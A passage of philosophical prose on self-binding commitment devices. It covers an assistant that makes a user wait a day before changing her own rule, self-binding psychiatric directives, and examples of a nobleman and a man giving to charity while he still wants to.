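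The day's notice helps the assistant deal with requests from Alice that all look the same. A craving has usually passed by the next day, but a corrected test result or a new view of life still gives her a reason to change the rule. The assistant can grant any request she repeats without guessing the reason for it. However, Alice must wait a day even when she has a good reason to change the rule. Waiting would not work for severe mental illness, because an episode can outlast any reasonable notice period, so directives depend on an assessment of the patient's capacity.

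Some evidence suggests that people find such safeguards adequate. Van Melle and colleagues found that people who had used self-binding directives seldom raised critics' fundamental objections, such as that the person may have changed their mind or that old consent may no longer be valid. They mostly described problems that better safeguards could address, including that patients and staff did not review or update the directives often enough.

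A commitment device with these limits would do little for the nobleman. His ideals have faded for good, so he would still want the land after any waiting period, and once the instruction expired he could keep it. People who fear losing their ideals can often do better by acting on them straight away. Fernando can give money to charity today, while he still wants to, and nobody will have to overrule him when he retires. The young nobleman cannot do this because he has not inherited the land yet.
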